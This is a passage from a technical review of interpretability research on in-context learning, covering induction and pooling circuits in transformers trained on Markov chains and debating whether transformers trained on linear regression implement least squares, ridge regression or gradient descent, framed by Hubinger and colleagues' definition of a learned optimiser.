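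Both groups call their new chains out-of-distribution, but these chains come from the same random source as the training chains, so they are new tasks from a familiar distribution. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly criticises an earlier study of Markov chains for not testing whether the network still predicted well when the source changed. Park and colleagues do report preliminary experiments in which some networks generalised to chains from essentially arbitrary sources. We would expect this of 2-Gen, which uses the source only for its small correction to the counts.

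### Attention measurements and edge ablation

Gibson and colleagues then looked for each strategy inside the network, starting with the attention weights. They measured how much weight the first attention layer gives to the previous state, and how much the second gives to positions just after earlier occurrences of the current state. They also calculated the effective number of positions each layer attends to, which is 256 if the layer spreads its weight evenly over 256 positions and 1 if it puts all its weight on one.

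| Strategy | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen and 1-Mem | Spread over the sequence | Not needed to identify the strategy |
| 2-Gen | Previous state | Positions after earlier occurrences of the current state |
| 2-Mem | Previous state | Spread over the sequence |

These patterns changed at the same values of K and the same points in training as the predictions did. But a layer can attend to something that has no effect on the output, so the researchers also intervened.

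Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so Gibson and colleagues represented the network as a graph with 23 edges, each carrying a vector from one component to another. In edge ablation, they replaced the vector on one edge with its average over a batch of 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the edges with the largest effects, ablated all the others at once, and then tried adding and removing edges. The resulting circuits retained much of the network's performance. Removing an edge made them worse, and adding one usually helped little.

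The evidence is less clear for memorisation than for generalisation. The clean memorising circuits come from a network trained on 32 chains. At 64 and 128 chains, the 2-Mem circuit performed poorly by itself, and adding edges improved it only gradually. Formal results also show that more than one circuit can pass tests of this kind.

### The induction circuit

The researchers found an induction circuit underlying 2-Gen. This matching-and-copying mechanism also appears in small image-labelling transformers, but here it averages over all the matches instead of copying one. In the sequence A B B A B B A B B, the first attention layer marks each position with the state that came before it. Because the current state is B, the second layer attends to the five positions marked "after B". Those positions hold B, A, B, A and B, so the average gives A a share of 2/5. Later components turn this average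 into the final prediction, which would be 0.43 under 2-Gen because it adds 1 to each state's count.

In the usual account of this circuit, the second attention layer reads the current state and the first layer's marks directly. In the network that Gibson and colleagues traced, both signals went through the first feed-forward block, so the same calculation can be wired in different ways. A transformer seems to need two layers for this circuit. Gibson and colleagues' one-layer network never used transitions, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) notes that a single layer cannot represent an induction circuit efficiently. "Counting" is a slight simplification, because positions that match only partly can also contribute, which smooths the estimate, according to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026).

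Gibson and colleagues found, in a simplified transformer, that marking previous states and the matching step each help very slightly without the other. The two halves seem useless separately, and Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that training might miss an algorithm for this reason. But in a random ten-state chain, for example, a state returns after two steps about 10.8 per cent of the time on average, against 10 per cent by chance, so attending to the previous state slightly improves prediction. When Gibson and colleagues removed this correlation from the data, attention to the previous state grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory predicted. Once both halves are strong enough, the loss falls steeply, which explains the sudden jump to 2-Gen.

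### The encode, pool and decode circuit

For 2-Mem, the first attention layer and feed-forward block encode each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ. The second attention layer pools these vectors by averaging them over the sequence, and the second feed-forward block decodes the average together with the current state:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(previous state, state)

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

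The encoding has to be nonlinear. If the vector for a pair were the sum of a vector for its first state and a vector for its second, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs, and it would not distinguish the switching and staying chains.

Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector. To test this interpretation, they saved the task vectors from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted them while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted from the first chain's table, applied to the current state of the second sequence. This also worked at 64 and 128 chains, so it supports the general account even where the traced circuit was incomplete. They also trained linear probes on the task vectors. When K was small enough for the size of the network, the probes recovered the chain's identity better than they would from a vector built to record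 transition frequencies. They did not find the transition frequencies encoded to a comparable degree.

### Generalisation that appears and then vanishes

Which circuit develops depends on how quickly each one forms. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, while memorising takes longer with more chains. If both contribute to the prediction, training gives more weight to whichever currently does better, and the other receives a weaker signal to improve. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model ends up relying on memorisation.

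Two interventions support this account. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of previous-state attention to a tenth of its normal rate, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorisation easier by giving the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, the threshold rose about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks at the threshold, changing only the random seed. Each network either developed the induction circuit early or still lacked it after 50,000 steps. A researcher therefore could not tell from the architecture and training data alone which algorithm one of these networks had learned.

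Above the threshold, the induction circuit forms first, but memorisation can still achieve a lower training loss. With further training, the network slowly shifts towards memorisation and performs worse on new chains. Park and colleagues saw this in a network trained on 128 chains. Its error on new chains fell sharply after about 600 steps and later rose again, while its error on training chains did not rise. A researcher who tested the network soon after the fall would conclude that it had learned to estimate any chain from the source, but the same test much later in training would give a worse result.

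Park and colleagues could nevertheless predict the change without testing on new chains. They described the network's output as a weighted mixture of the four strategies, fitted the weights on training chains alone, and used them to calculate the error on new chains. The calculation reproduced both the fall and the rise. A good fit to the outputs doesn't prove that four separate mechanisms exist, but they also found some evidence inside the networks. They could reconstruct training tables from the feed-forward neurons once a network had returned to 2-Mem, but not while it was using 2-Gen.

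With enough chains, the network should run out of room to store them and go on generalising indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues estimate this second threshold at around 7,000 chains, by extrapolating from how much later memorisation takes over as K grows. Extrapolating from the share of chains that networks memorise gives about 5,000. The thresholds also depend on the set-up. When Park and colleagues made their network four times wider, it needed 16 times as many chains before 2-Gen appeared, presumably because a larger network can store more tables. With only two states per chain, 2-Gen did not appear even with 2,048 chains.

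### Two mechanisms with the same performance

Gibson and colleagues found that the pooling circuit can generalise as well as memorise. They built a stripped-down network that encodes neighbouring pairs, averages them and decodes the result, but cannot form an induction circuit. With few training chains, it memorised. If the task vector was large enough, the network's loss on both training and new chains approached that of 2-Gen, the best possible strategy for new chains, as the number of training chains grew.

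The pooling circuit needs a vector of roughly 100 numbers because a ten-state chain has 10 × 10 transitions. A vector of that size can hold the whole table of observed transition frequencies, and the decoder can read off the row for the current state. The induction circuit collects only the transitions out of the current state, while the pooling circuit summarises all transitions before selecting the relevant ones, but both make the same predictions. The result also held in the full transformer when the researchers forced its second attention layer to spread its weight evenly. With that change, all four strategies appeared once the network had about 100 numbers per position, compared with 64 in the standard version.

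This is the clearest case so far of two mechanisms that a perfect score cannot separate. Both match 2-Gen, so the divergence measure cannot distinguish them even when unseen chains are included, but attention measurements can. Identifying the strategy takes the behavioural test as well as the circuit, because the pooling circuit may be retrieving a stored table or reading a freshly estimated one. The pooling circuit generalised only where the design ruled out an induction circuit, so it may be rare in ordinary transformers. Other architectures add to the possible mechanisms. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a proof of concept in Mamba, which carries a running summary instead of using attention, where a single layer can produce the same kind of smoothed transition counts.

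### Whether counting transitions is optimisation

Without the added 1s, 2-Gen's estimates are the transition probabilities that make the observed sequence most probable. In that sense the counts solve an optimisation problem, just as the least-squares formula does when fitting a line, but neither procedure compares alternative solutions. The induction circuit finds matching positions and averages their contents. It never generates a transition table or scores one against the sequence, so it is not an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A definition wide enough to include it would also have to count taking an average as optimisation.

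2-Mem more plausibly counts as search, since its formula scores every stored chain by how well it fits the sequence. A pooling circuit could calculate these scores in one pass, because the logarithm of a chain's probability of producing a sequence is essentially a sum over neighbouring pairs. Each switch between A and B would add log 0.8 to the switching chain's score and log 0.2 to the staying chain's. The probes suggest that the task vector represents how likely each stored chain is, which fits this picture but does not show that the network calculates the scores this way. Even if it does, it compares a fixed list of chains and blends their predictions instead of choosing one, which is at most a very limited form of search. As with the three stored slopes, the network that fails on new tasks is closer to searching than the one that succeeds.

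## Linear regression in context: comparing predictions with least squares

In linear regression, researchers can calculate the error of least squares after any number of examples and compare it with a network's error after the same number. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* for transformers they had trained to fit linear functions from examples in the input.

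A linear function multiplies each coordinate of an input x by its own weight and adds up the products, which gives y = w · x. Garg and colleagues used inputs with 20 coordinates. For each sequence they drew a new weight vector w and new inputs, taking every entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and they added no noise to the outputs. The network had to predict each output from the input-output pairs before it. It had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and it trained only on these sequences, 64 per step for 500,000 steps.

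They divided the squared error by 20, so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Twenty examples are enough to determine all 20 weights, so least squares makes no error from then on. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

With fewer than 20 examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and least squares picks the shortest. After k examples, it has recovered the part of w that lies in the k directions covered by the inputs and sets the rest to zero. Its expected error is therefore 1 − k/20, or 0.5 after ten examples. The network performed comparably here too. Garg and colleagues also measured how the network's prediction changed as they moved the query slightly, which shows the weights it is in effect applying near that query. These weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the part of w that least squares recovers.

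Two simpler methods did much worse. One averages the outputs of the three inputs nearest to the query. The other estimates the weights by averaging the products of inputs and outputs:

ŵ = (1/k) Σ y_i x_i

A single step of gradient descent gives the same result if it starts from zero, minimises half the summed squared error and has a step size of 1/k. Its expected error after 40 examples is 21/40, or about 0.53, and the best fixed step size lowers that only to about 0.34. The network's error of 0.0006 therefore rules out a single step of gradient descent, but not a larger number of steps.

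### Why stored weight vectors cannot explain the result

The network was trained on about 32 million weight vectors. Garg and colleagues simulated how well it could do if it had stored them all and always used the one closest to the correct vector. The resulting error was 0.216, which is 360 times the network's actual error. They also trained a network on only 10,000 weight vectors. Using the closest of those would give an error of 0.505, yet this network did almost as well as the original.

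The calculation assumes the network picks one stored vector. A network that mixed stored vectors could do far better, because any 20 independent vectors can be combined to produce any other. But working out the right mixture from the examples is the same regression problem in different coordinates, so a network that did this would have learned to do regression. The claim that this network did not memorise its answers is therefore very well supported.

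### The argument from these results to gradient descent

A commenter on LessWrong went further and took the results as sufficient behavioural evidence that transformers implement "something close to gradient descent". If that were right, the network would contain an optimiser on the definition of Hubinger and colleagues. The argument has four premises:

1. A transformer can learn small neural networks in context about as accurately as 5,000 steps of gradient descent on the same examples.
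2. Heuristics such as averaging the nearest neighbours do not explain its performance.
3. The inputs have too many dimensions for the transformer to rely on weights memorised in training.
4. It copes fairly well with changes in the inputs, so its method must resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm.

The evidence for these four premises comes from two different transformers, so strictly speaking, no single network satisfies them all. The comparison with 5,000 steps concerns a transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on functions computed by random two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units. The lookup calculation and the tests with changed inputs concern the transformer trained on linear functions.

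The figure of 5,000 steps accurately describes the baseline, a two-layer network that Garg and colleagues trained on the examples in each prompt using Adam, a variant of gradient descent. After 100 examples, both this network and the transformer had an error of 0.17. But the transformer passes its input through its 12 layers only once. To imitate the baseline literally, each layer would have to carry out more than 400 updates, each depending on the one before. At best, the transformer reaches a similar result in far fewer sequential steps.

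Its predictions may not even be similar to those of least squares, because two methods can have the same average error and make different predictions. If their errors were uncorrelated, the mean squared difference between their predictions would be 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.34, twice either method's error. Comparing errors is more informative when they are tiny, as with 40 examples of a linear function, since two predictions close to the truth must be close to each other, but at that point every sound method's predictions are close to the truth.

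Testing the transformer trained on neural networks with linear functions better supports the first premise. The transformer learned these functions much more slowly than least squares does, and about as slowly as the baseline.

| Examples | Transformer | Two-layer network trained with Adam | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |

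A shared inefficiency is stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than a shared success is. But any learner whose prior favours two-layer networks will be slow to identify a function as linear, whether or not it uses gradient descent. The transformer's error after 100 examples is also three times the baseline's.

The second premise holds for the heuristics that Garg and colleagues tried, at least on linear functions. In one test they gave each coordinate a fixed sign across all the examples, so the query almost always lay in a different region from every example. Nearest neighbours did badly, while the transformer's error after 40 examples was 0.004. This test excludes a few specific heuristics, and the lookup calculation supports the third premise, but neither result is evidence for gradient descent over any other method of regression.

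### Training rewards agreement with least squares

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, worked out which predictions minimise the training loss in this kind of experiment. For squared error, the best prediction is always the average of the possible outputs, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and the outputs contain noise of variance σ², this average is

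prediction = xᵀ (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y holds their outputs and x is the query. The formula is known as ridge regression. It works like least squares, except that the added term pulls the estimated weights towards zero. With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and σ² = 1, the slope is 10 / (5 + 1) = 1.67 instead of 2. As the noise goes to zero, the formula becomes least squares.

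Any network that trained well enough in the original experiment would therefore match least squares on data like its training data, whatever algorithm it used internally, so agreement shows mainly that training succeeded.

To see whether the ability depends on the transformer, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz built a simpler network. It puts each example through a small network separately, averages the results, and uses a second small network to turn the average into an estimate of the weights. A third applies the estimate to the query:

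prediction = ψ( ρ( average of φ(x_i, y_i) ), x )

This design has no attention, and the examples affect one another only through the average. On familiar data with ten coordinates, it also learned in context, though less accurately than a transformer. The average could in principle hold the products that the ridge formula needs, much as the pooling circuit for Markov chains can hold a whole table of transitions. It is unknown whether the trained network used the average this way. Its success shows that an architecture very different from a transformer can also produce an error curve that falls with more examples.

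Changing the training distribution tests this account, because least squares is then no longer the best predictor. Cao, Trinh and colleagues drew the weights from other distributions in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (March 2026). When the weights came from an exponential distribution, so that they were never negative and averaged 1, the transformer beat least squares, ridge regression and two methods based on absolute errors for contexts of up to about 30 examples.

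The advantage is easy to see before the first example, when least squares sets every weight to zero and has an expected squared error of 2 per weight. Setting every weight to 1 instead halves that error. With weights from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero but has heavier tails than the normal, the transformer's lead was gone after about 25 examples. When the weight vectors all had length one and were equally likely to point in any direction, the transformer had no lead.

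Cao and colleagues interpret this as the networks implicitly inferring the weights' distribution from the prompt. If each network was tested on the kind of weights it had trained on, as their account suggests, a simpler explanation is that it had already learned the distribution in training and had no need to infer it. On either interpretation, these transformers were not applying plain least squares, because they outperformed it.

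### How the range of training tasks affects transfer

What a network has absorbed about its training tasks can also hurt it when the tasks change. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this by varying the number of weight vectors used in training and comparing the network with a predictor for which those vectors are the only possibilities. That predictor is the regression counterpart of 2-Mem, since it averages the stored vectors according to how well each fits the examples:

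ŵ = Σ w_j p(examples | w_j) / Σ p(examples | w_j)

It is ideal as long as every test task comes from the store. With enough tasks, the network departs from this ideal, which the title of their paper calls "the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning". This departure is an improvement on new tasks.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the range of the tasks as well as their number. Their weight vectors had ten coordinates and length one, so they were points on a sphere. Each network trained only on vectors within a certain angle of a fixed direction, a region called a cap. The researchers then tested it on vectors at all angles from the centre of the cap to almost directly opposite it.

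Networks trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135 degrees.

The networks transferred to tasks that training excluded, but training excluded a smaller share of tasks than one might expect from the angle. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94 per cent of the surface. A cap of 90 degrees covers half, and networks trained on that cap did not transfer fully.

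The failures of networks trained on narrow caps rule out several algorithms. Reversing w changes the sign of every output. The predictions of least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent starting from zero then change sign too, so their errors are the same size at 180 degrees as at 0. A network that is accurate at the centre of its cap but inaccurate on the opposite side cannot be computing any of these.

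The network could still be running gradient descent from a different starting point. Suppose it starts at the centre of a 15-degree cap. A task at the edge of the cap is 0.26 away, and a task on the opposite side of the sphere is 2 away. After the same number of steps, the remaining squared error would be about 59 times as large for the opposite task. The network's scores would look like a failure to generalise, even though it was an optimiser with a starting point suited to its training tasks.

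Goddard and colleagues found other signs that narrow training builds assumptions about the task into a network. Within their caps, networks trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees predicted better than least squares when given few examples, but the network trained on a 15-degree cap predicted worse than least squares when given many. The networks were not simply Bayesian predictors for their caps, though. Such a predictor could never return a weight vector outside the cap, yet networks trained on caps of 45 degrees or more did better outside the cap than the nearest vector inside it would. They also coped with weight vectors shorter than any in training.

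### Changes in the inputs

The commenter's fourth premise was that the transformer still performs well on changed inputs. Garg and colleagues tested the network trained on linear functions on a range of such inputs. Least squares has no error in any of these tests after 40 examples.

| Change | Transformer's error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs confined to 10 of 20 dimensions | 0.00057 |
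| Query in a different region from the examples | 0.004 |
| Weights doubled | 0.0016 |
| Weights tripled | 0.0278 |
| Inputs divided by three | 0.30 |
| Inputs doubled | 0.043 |
| Inputs tripled | 0.58 |

The network is robust to some of these changes and not to others. Its sensitivity to input size is roughly what one would expect from gradient descent with step sizes fixed in training. In the earlier example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), each step halved the remaining error in the slope. With the same step size and inputs three times smaller, each step removes under 6 per cent of the error, leaving 84 per cent after three steps. With inputs three times larger, each step overshoots and multiplies the error by 3.5. Changing the weights instead of the inputs does not affect this rate. However, if the network literally took a series of overshooting steps, its error would be far larger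 than 0.58.

A different test points towards least squares. Garg and colleagues added noise to the outputs, which made ridge regression the best method, but the network had never trained on noise. It tracked least squares closely except near 20 examples, where the error of both methods peaked. Least squares has this peak because 20 examples leave it just enough freedom to fit the noise exactly. Stopping gradient descent early smooths out the peak, so the result is some evidence that the network isn't doing a short run of gradient descent.

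When Ahuja and Lopez-Paz shifted the average of each input coordinate from 0 to 2, the transformer got worse gradually and the simpler network became erratic. At an average of 4, neither learned in context any longer. The correct answer after enough examples is the same in all these cases, so the networks did not get worse because the task had become harder for least squares.

*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) most directly challenges the idea that the network runs least squares. The researchers again used 20 coordinates, but confined all the training inputs to a randomly chosen ten-dimensional subspace. They then tested the network on inputs from that subspace, from the ten dimensions at right angles to it, and from the full space. Least squares works in all three. The transformer did well in the training subspace, but its error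 rose sharply on inputs from the other ten dimensions and from the full space. The error grew steadily as the researchers blended unfamiliar inputs into familiar ones.

Garg and colleagues had also confined inputs to ten dimensions, without hurting their network's performance. But their network had trained on inputs spanning all 20 dimensions, so its training had covered every direction.

The network's errors also did not match those of least squares applied to only the familiar part of each input. Hill and colleagues made this comparison to test whether the network runs least squares on that part and ignores the rest. They removed the unfamiliar part of each input but kept the original outputs.

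A sound algorithm could still fail in a way that this control does not cover. The first layer of the network multiplies each input by a matrix. During training, the error never depended on what this matrix does to the ten missing directions, so its effect on them is arbitrary. Even if the later layers computed least squares perfectly, they would receive a distorted version of the unfamiliar inputs and return wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that the network as a whole does not compute least squares on all inputs, but it does not rule out that some part of the network does.

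Hill and colleagues found very similar results when they confined the weight vectors, rather than the inputs, to ten dimensions. In this case, a good learner should do badly on weight vectors from the other ten dimensions. If w always lies in the same ten dimensions, the best strategy is to assume so, which reduces the number of examples needed from 20 to 10. A Bayesian predictor with that assumption would fail in the same way.

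The researchers also looked at the activations just before the output. For prompts from the training distribution, these varied mainly along two fixed directions. A boundary that should contain 95 per cent of these prompts contained only about 19 per cent of the prompts from the unfamiliar subspace. So the activations are unusual when the predictions go wrong. This could help to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the same would be true of almost any algorithm operating outside its training range.

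### The missing precision

Hill and colleagues found that, even on familiar data, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude above that of least squares once the examples outnumbered the dimensions. They consider this clear evidence that the transformer does not emulate least squares. It is clear evidence that the transformer does not compute the exact formula to the computer's full accuracy, but an imprecise version of least squares would also leave such a gap.

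Training puts little pressure on the network to close this gap. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the loss is the average error over all 41 positions in a sequence, and no method can avoid errors at the first 20. Those errors contribute 10.5/41, or about 0.26, to the loss. Removing an error of 0.0006 from each of the last 20 positions would lower the loss by about 0.0003, or roughly 0.1 per cent.

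Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested whether a larger network closes the gap. They fixed the problem at 20 equations with five unknowns and trained transformers of up to 64 layers. If each layer carried out one step of an iterative algorithm, adding layers should keep reducing the error until it reached the limit of the computer's arithmetic, a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding steps of gradient descent does. The error then levelled off near 10⁻⁸ and differed very little between 32 and 64 layers.

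Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplication. Gradient descent repeatedly multiplies inputs by errors, and attention has no direct way to multiply two of its inputs together. They proved that a single attention layer with one head cannot square its inputs exactly. In experiments, two-layer transformers learned to copy and to add with errors below 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer transformers had errors of about 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. A transformer might therefore follow the steps of gradient descent and still have an error far above the limit set by the computer's numerical precision.

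Their test with unfamiliar targets is harder to reconcile with gradient descent. They made the unknown weights ten times larger, which enlarges the outputs without changing the inputs. The error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of 10⁸. Because the error is squared, the tenfold change in scale accounts for only a factor of 100, leaving a factor of a million unexplained. Badly chosen step sizes cannot explain the rest, since the right step size depends only on the inputs. Imprecise multiplication might explain it, if the network approximates products well over the range of numbers that occurred in training and badly outside that range.

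Liu and colleagues also trained architectures that can multiply exactly to carry out a single step of gradient descent, then applied that step repeatedly. The error fell to about 10⁻¹³, and on the unfamiliar targets it worsened 10,000 times less than the transformer's. Because these networks were trained directly on the algorithm, they are not evidence that ordinary training produces it. But they do show how a network that runs gradient descent behaves when the targets change, and the ordinary transformer did not behave that way.

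### A test that would separate the remaining explanations

The failures show that these transformers do not compute exact least squares on every input. They also undermine the commenter's fourth premise, because a general-purpose algorithm should not depend so heavily on which directions, sizes and averages appeared in training. But the network could still be an optimiser that searches from a learned starting point, takes steps whose sizes suit only familiar inputs, or carries out correct steps with inaccurate arithmetic. It could also apply a learned formula without searching.

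These possibilities predict different patterns of error. Suppose a researcher chooses the examples so that the inputs vary along separate, perpendicular directions, and lets λ stand for the sum of the squared inputs along one of them. Least squares recovers the whole of the true weight in that direction, whatever λ is. Gradient descent that starts from zero and takes T steps of size η recovers the fraction

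1 − (1 − ηλ)^T

while ridge regression, which assumes that weights are probably small, recovers λ / (λ + σ²). With three steps of size 0.1 and a σ² of 1, the fractions are as follows.

| Method | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three steps of gradient descent | 0.27 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

At λ = 5 a researcher could easily mistake one method for another. At λ = 20 gradient descent overshoots to twice the true weight, while ridge regression comes close to it. Varying the step size from step to step changes the curve for gradient descent, but the curve is still a polynomial in λ and so grows without bound as λ increases. To measure the fractions in a real network, a researcher could move the query slightly along each direction and record the change in the prediction, as Garg and colleagues did for w as a whole.

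Poor arithmetic should instead produce errors that depend on the size of the numbers involved, and these errors should shrink in an architecture that multiplies exactly. With a learned starting point, the prediction would not simply change sign when the researcher flips the sign of every output. If the starting point acts as a prior, its influence should also fade as examples accumulate.

In the closest existing test, Garg and colleagues made the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, with 400 times as much variance in the strongest direction as in the weakest. The network matched least squares for the first ten examples, then stopped improving. A fixed number of gradient steps and a ridge-like formula would both produce this result, since both underfit directions with a small λ. Telling them apart requires testing directions with a λ larger than any in training, where a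 network may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to its algorithm.

Even a close match with the gradient-descent curve would not quite establish that the network searches, because the network might evaluate the polynomial directly, without forming successive estimates of the weights.

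## Linear regression in context: evidence from weights and activations

Gradient descent on squared error consists of multiplications and additions, and so does a slightly simplified form of attention. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) used this to construct weights that make one attention layer perform exactly one gradient step. Researchers can look for those weights in a trained network instead of inferring the algorithm from the network's errors.

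Suppose the current weight vector is w₀. One step of size η on half the summed squared error gives

w₁ = w₀ + η Σ (y_i − w₀ · x_i) x_i

and the prediction for a query x becomes

w₁ · x = w₀ · x + η Σ (y_i − w₀ · x_i)(x_i · x)

An attention layer computes three vectors at each position, called the query, the key and the value. To update a position, it takes the inner product of that position's query q with every key k_i, which gives the attention scores. An ordinary layer turns the scores into attention weights with a function called softmax. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores, so the update is

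new content = old content + P Σ v_i (k_i · q)

where P is a learned matrix. This has the same form as the gradient step, and the terms match one by one.

| Attention layer | Gradient step |
|---|---|
| Old content | Current prediction, w₀ · x |
| Key k_i | Example input, x_i |
| Query q | Query input, x |
| Value v_i | Current error on the example, y_i − w₀ · x_i |
| Matrix P | Step size, η |

With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query at 3 and a starting slope of 0, the scores are 3 and 6 and the errors are 2 and 4. The layer changes the prediction from 0 to 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3, as one gradient step of size 0.1 would.

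The same layer also updates the examples by subtracting from each output the part that the new slope explains. The next layer then receives the remaining errors and can take another step.

| After layer | Errors on the two examples | Prediction at x = 3 | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

This network carries the errors and the prediction, which imply the slope, so no position has to hold the slope itself. A researcher who searched the activations for the slope values 1, 1.5 and 1.75 might not find them, even though the network was running gradient descent.

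A single step from zero is also a very simple operation. The prediction is η Σ y_i (x_i · x), the sum of the example outputs weighted by each input's similarity to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues accept that one such layer is equivalent to similarity-weighted averaging, which people would not ordinarily call optimisation. They argue that this equivalence holds only for a single layer, because deeper networks can keep reducing the error.

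The construction proves that suitable weights exist. This is weak evidence about trained networks, because transformers can represent many algorithms. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, gave one construction for gradient descent and another that builds the ridge regression solution one example at a time. They presented both as limits on how large a transformer needs to be to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

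### When training provably reaches a gradient step

In *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024), Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma worked out which weights give one layer of linear attention the lowest training loss. They drew the inputs and the regression weight vectors from standard normal distributions and added noise to the outputs. The layer's optimal weights implement one step of gradient descent from zero, with a suitable step size.

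Their proof also explains why, by showing that the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's effective weight vector and the ridge regression solution. Training therefore pushes the layer towards ridge regression, but that requires inverting a matrix, and one layer of linear attention can only multiply and add. The closest it can get is a fixed multiple of Σ y_i x_i.

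Gradient descent thus appears here as a substitute for a better method that the architecture rules out. A single step is far less accurate than the 12-layer network that Garg and colleagues trained, so the theorem explains a much weaker learner than the one whose performance first suggested gradient descent.

Mahankali and colleagues also found that when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the optimum becomes a preconditioned gradient step, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix so that each direction gets its own step size. When a random neural network generates the outputs, the optimum is still a gradient step for linear regression, even though no linear function fits the data. They attribute this second result to the limits of the architecture.

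A theorem about the best weights doesn't show that training finds them. Mahankali and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that it does for one linear layer trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The results for deeper networks are weaker. Ahn and colleagues (2023) showed that two steps of preconditioned gradient descent are optimal for two layers if most of the weights are fixed at zero. For more layers, they showed only that the gradient of the training loss can be arbitrarily close to zero at weights that implement one step per layer. Training could stall near such weights even though better ones may exist.

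These results concern networks that train on ready-made pairs of inputs and outputs, but language models train autoregressively, predicting each element of a sequence from the elements before it. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied this case with sequences that follow the rule x_{t+1} = W x_t, where W is a hidden diagonal matrix that changes from sequence to sequence. Its diagonal entries are complex numbers of size one, so each coordinate rotates without changing size.

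Training a single linear layer provably converges to one gradient step on the squared error Σ |x_{i+1} − W x_i|² if the network's initial weights have a simple diagonal form and the first vector of each sequence comes from a suitably symmetric distribution. Independent, mean-zero coordinates with finite higher moments satisfy the condition on the first vector.

The resulting network may still fail at its task. If the first vectors come from a normal distribution, the network's prediction is on average a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. For a coordinate that starts at x, the layer multiplies the correct next value by roughly a x², where a is the learned step size. The right step size is 1/x², which differs between sequences, but the network has to use the same one for all of them. Large values dominate the squared error, so training gives a = 1/(5σ²), where σ² is the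 variance of the starting values. Since x² averages σ², the factor a x² averages 1/5.

Changing only the first vector can also change the algorithm. Zheng and colleagues proved that when every sequence starts from a vector of ones, training does not end at a plain gradient step. In their simulations, it ended at something closer to a preconditioned step. Plain gradient descent returned when they held the off-diagonal weights at zero. The architecture and the rule for generating sequences were the same throughout, so knowing these is not enough to predict which algorithm training will find.

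### Trained weights compared with constructed weights

von Oswald and colleagues tested their construction by training a single layer of linear attention and comparing it with a layer whose weights they had set by hand. Each task had ten examples with ten coordinates. The constructed layer had one adjustable number, its step size, which they tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two layers made almost identical predictions and in effect applied almost identical weight vectors to the query.

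Since different algorithms can produce the same predictions, they then compared the layers' weights. Doubling one product of matrices in the layer and halving another leaves the output unchanged, so they first corrected for this kind of rescaling. The trained weights then visibly matched the constructed ones. When they averaged the two sets of weights, the resulting layer had the same loss as the two original layers. This is a demanding test, because averaging two networks that compute the same answers in different ways usually gives a network that carries out neither method well.

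The trained layer also fails where gradient descent fails. Von Oswald and colleagues tested both on wider ranges of inputs and larger weight vectors than any in training, and the errors of both rose together. In the running example, if the inputs double to 2 and 4 and the true slope stays at 2, one gradient descent step of size 0.1 gives a slope of 4, while least squares still gives 2. The shared failure is therefore evidence that the layer does not use least squares, which could not be inferred from cases where the layer and gradient descent both succeed.

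In a last test, the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it to be applied only once. With unscaled updates, both the layer and gradient descent soon diverged. When the researchers scaled each update by 0.75, both reduced the error steadily over 50 repetitions.

For this layer, the evidence makes another algorithm very unlikely. But the layer is so limited that it can do no better than one gradient step, as later theorems showed for very similar data. The more interesting networks have several layers, and after training these did not match plain gradient descent because they performed better.

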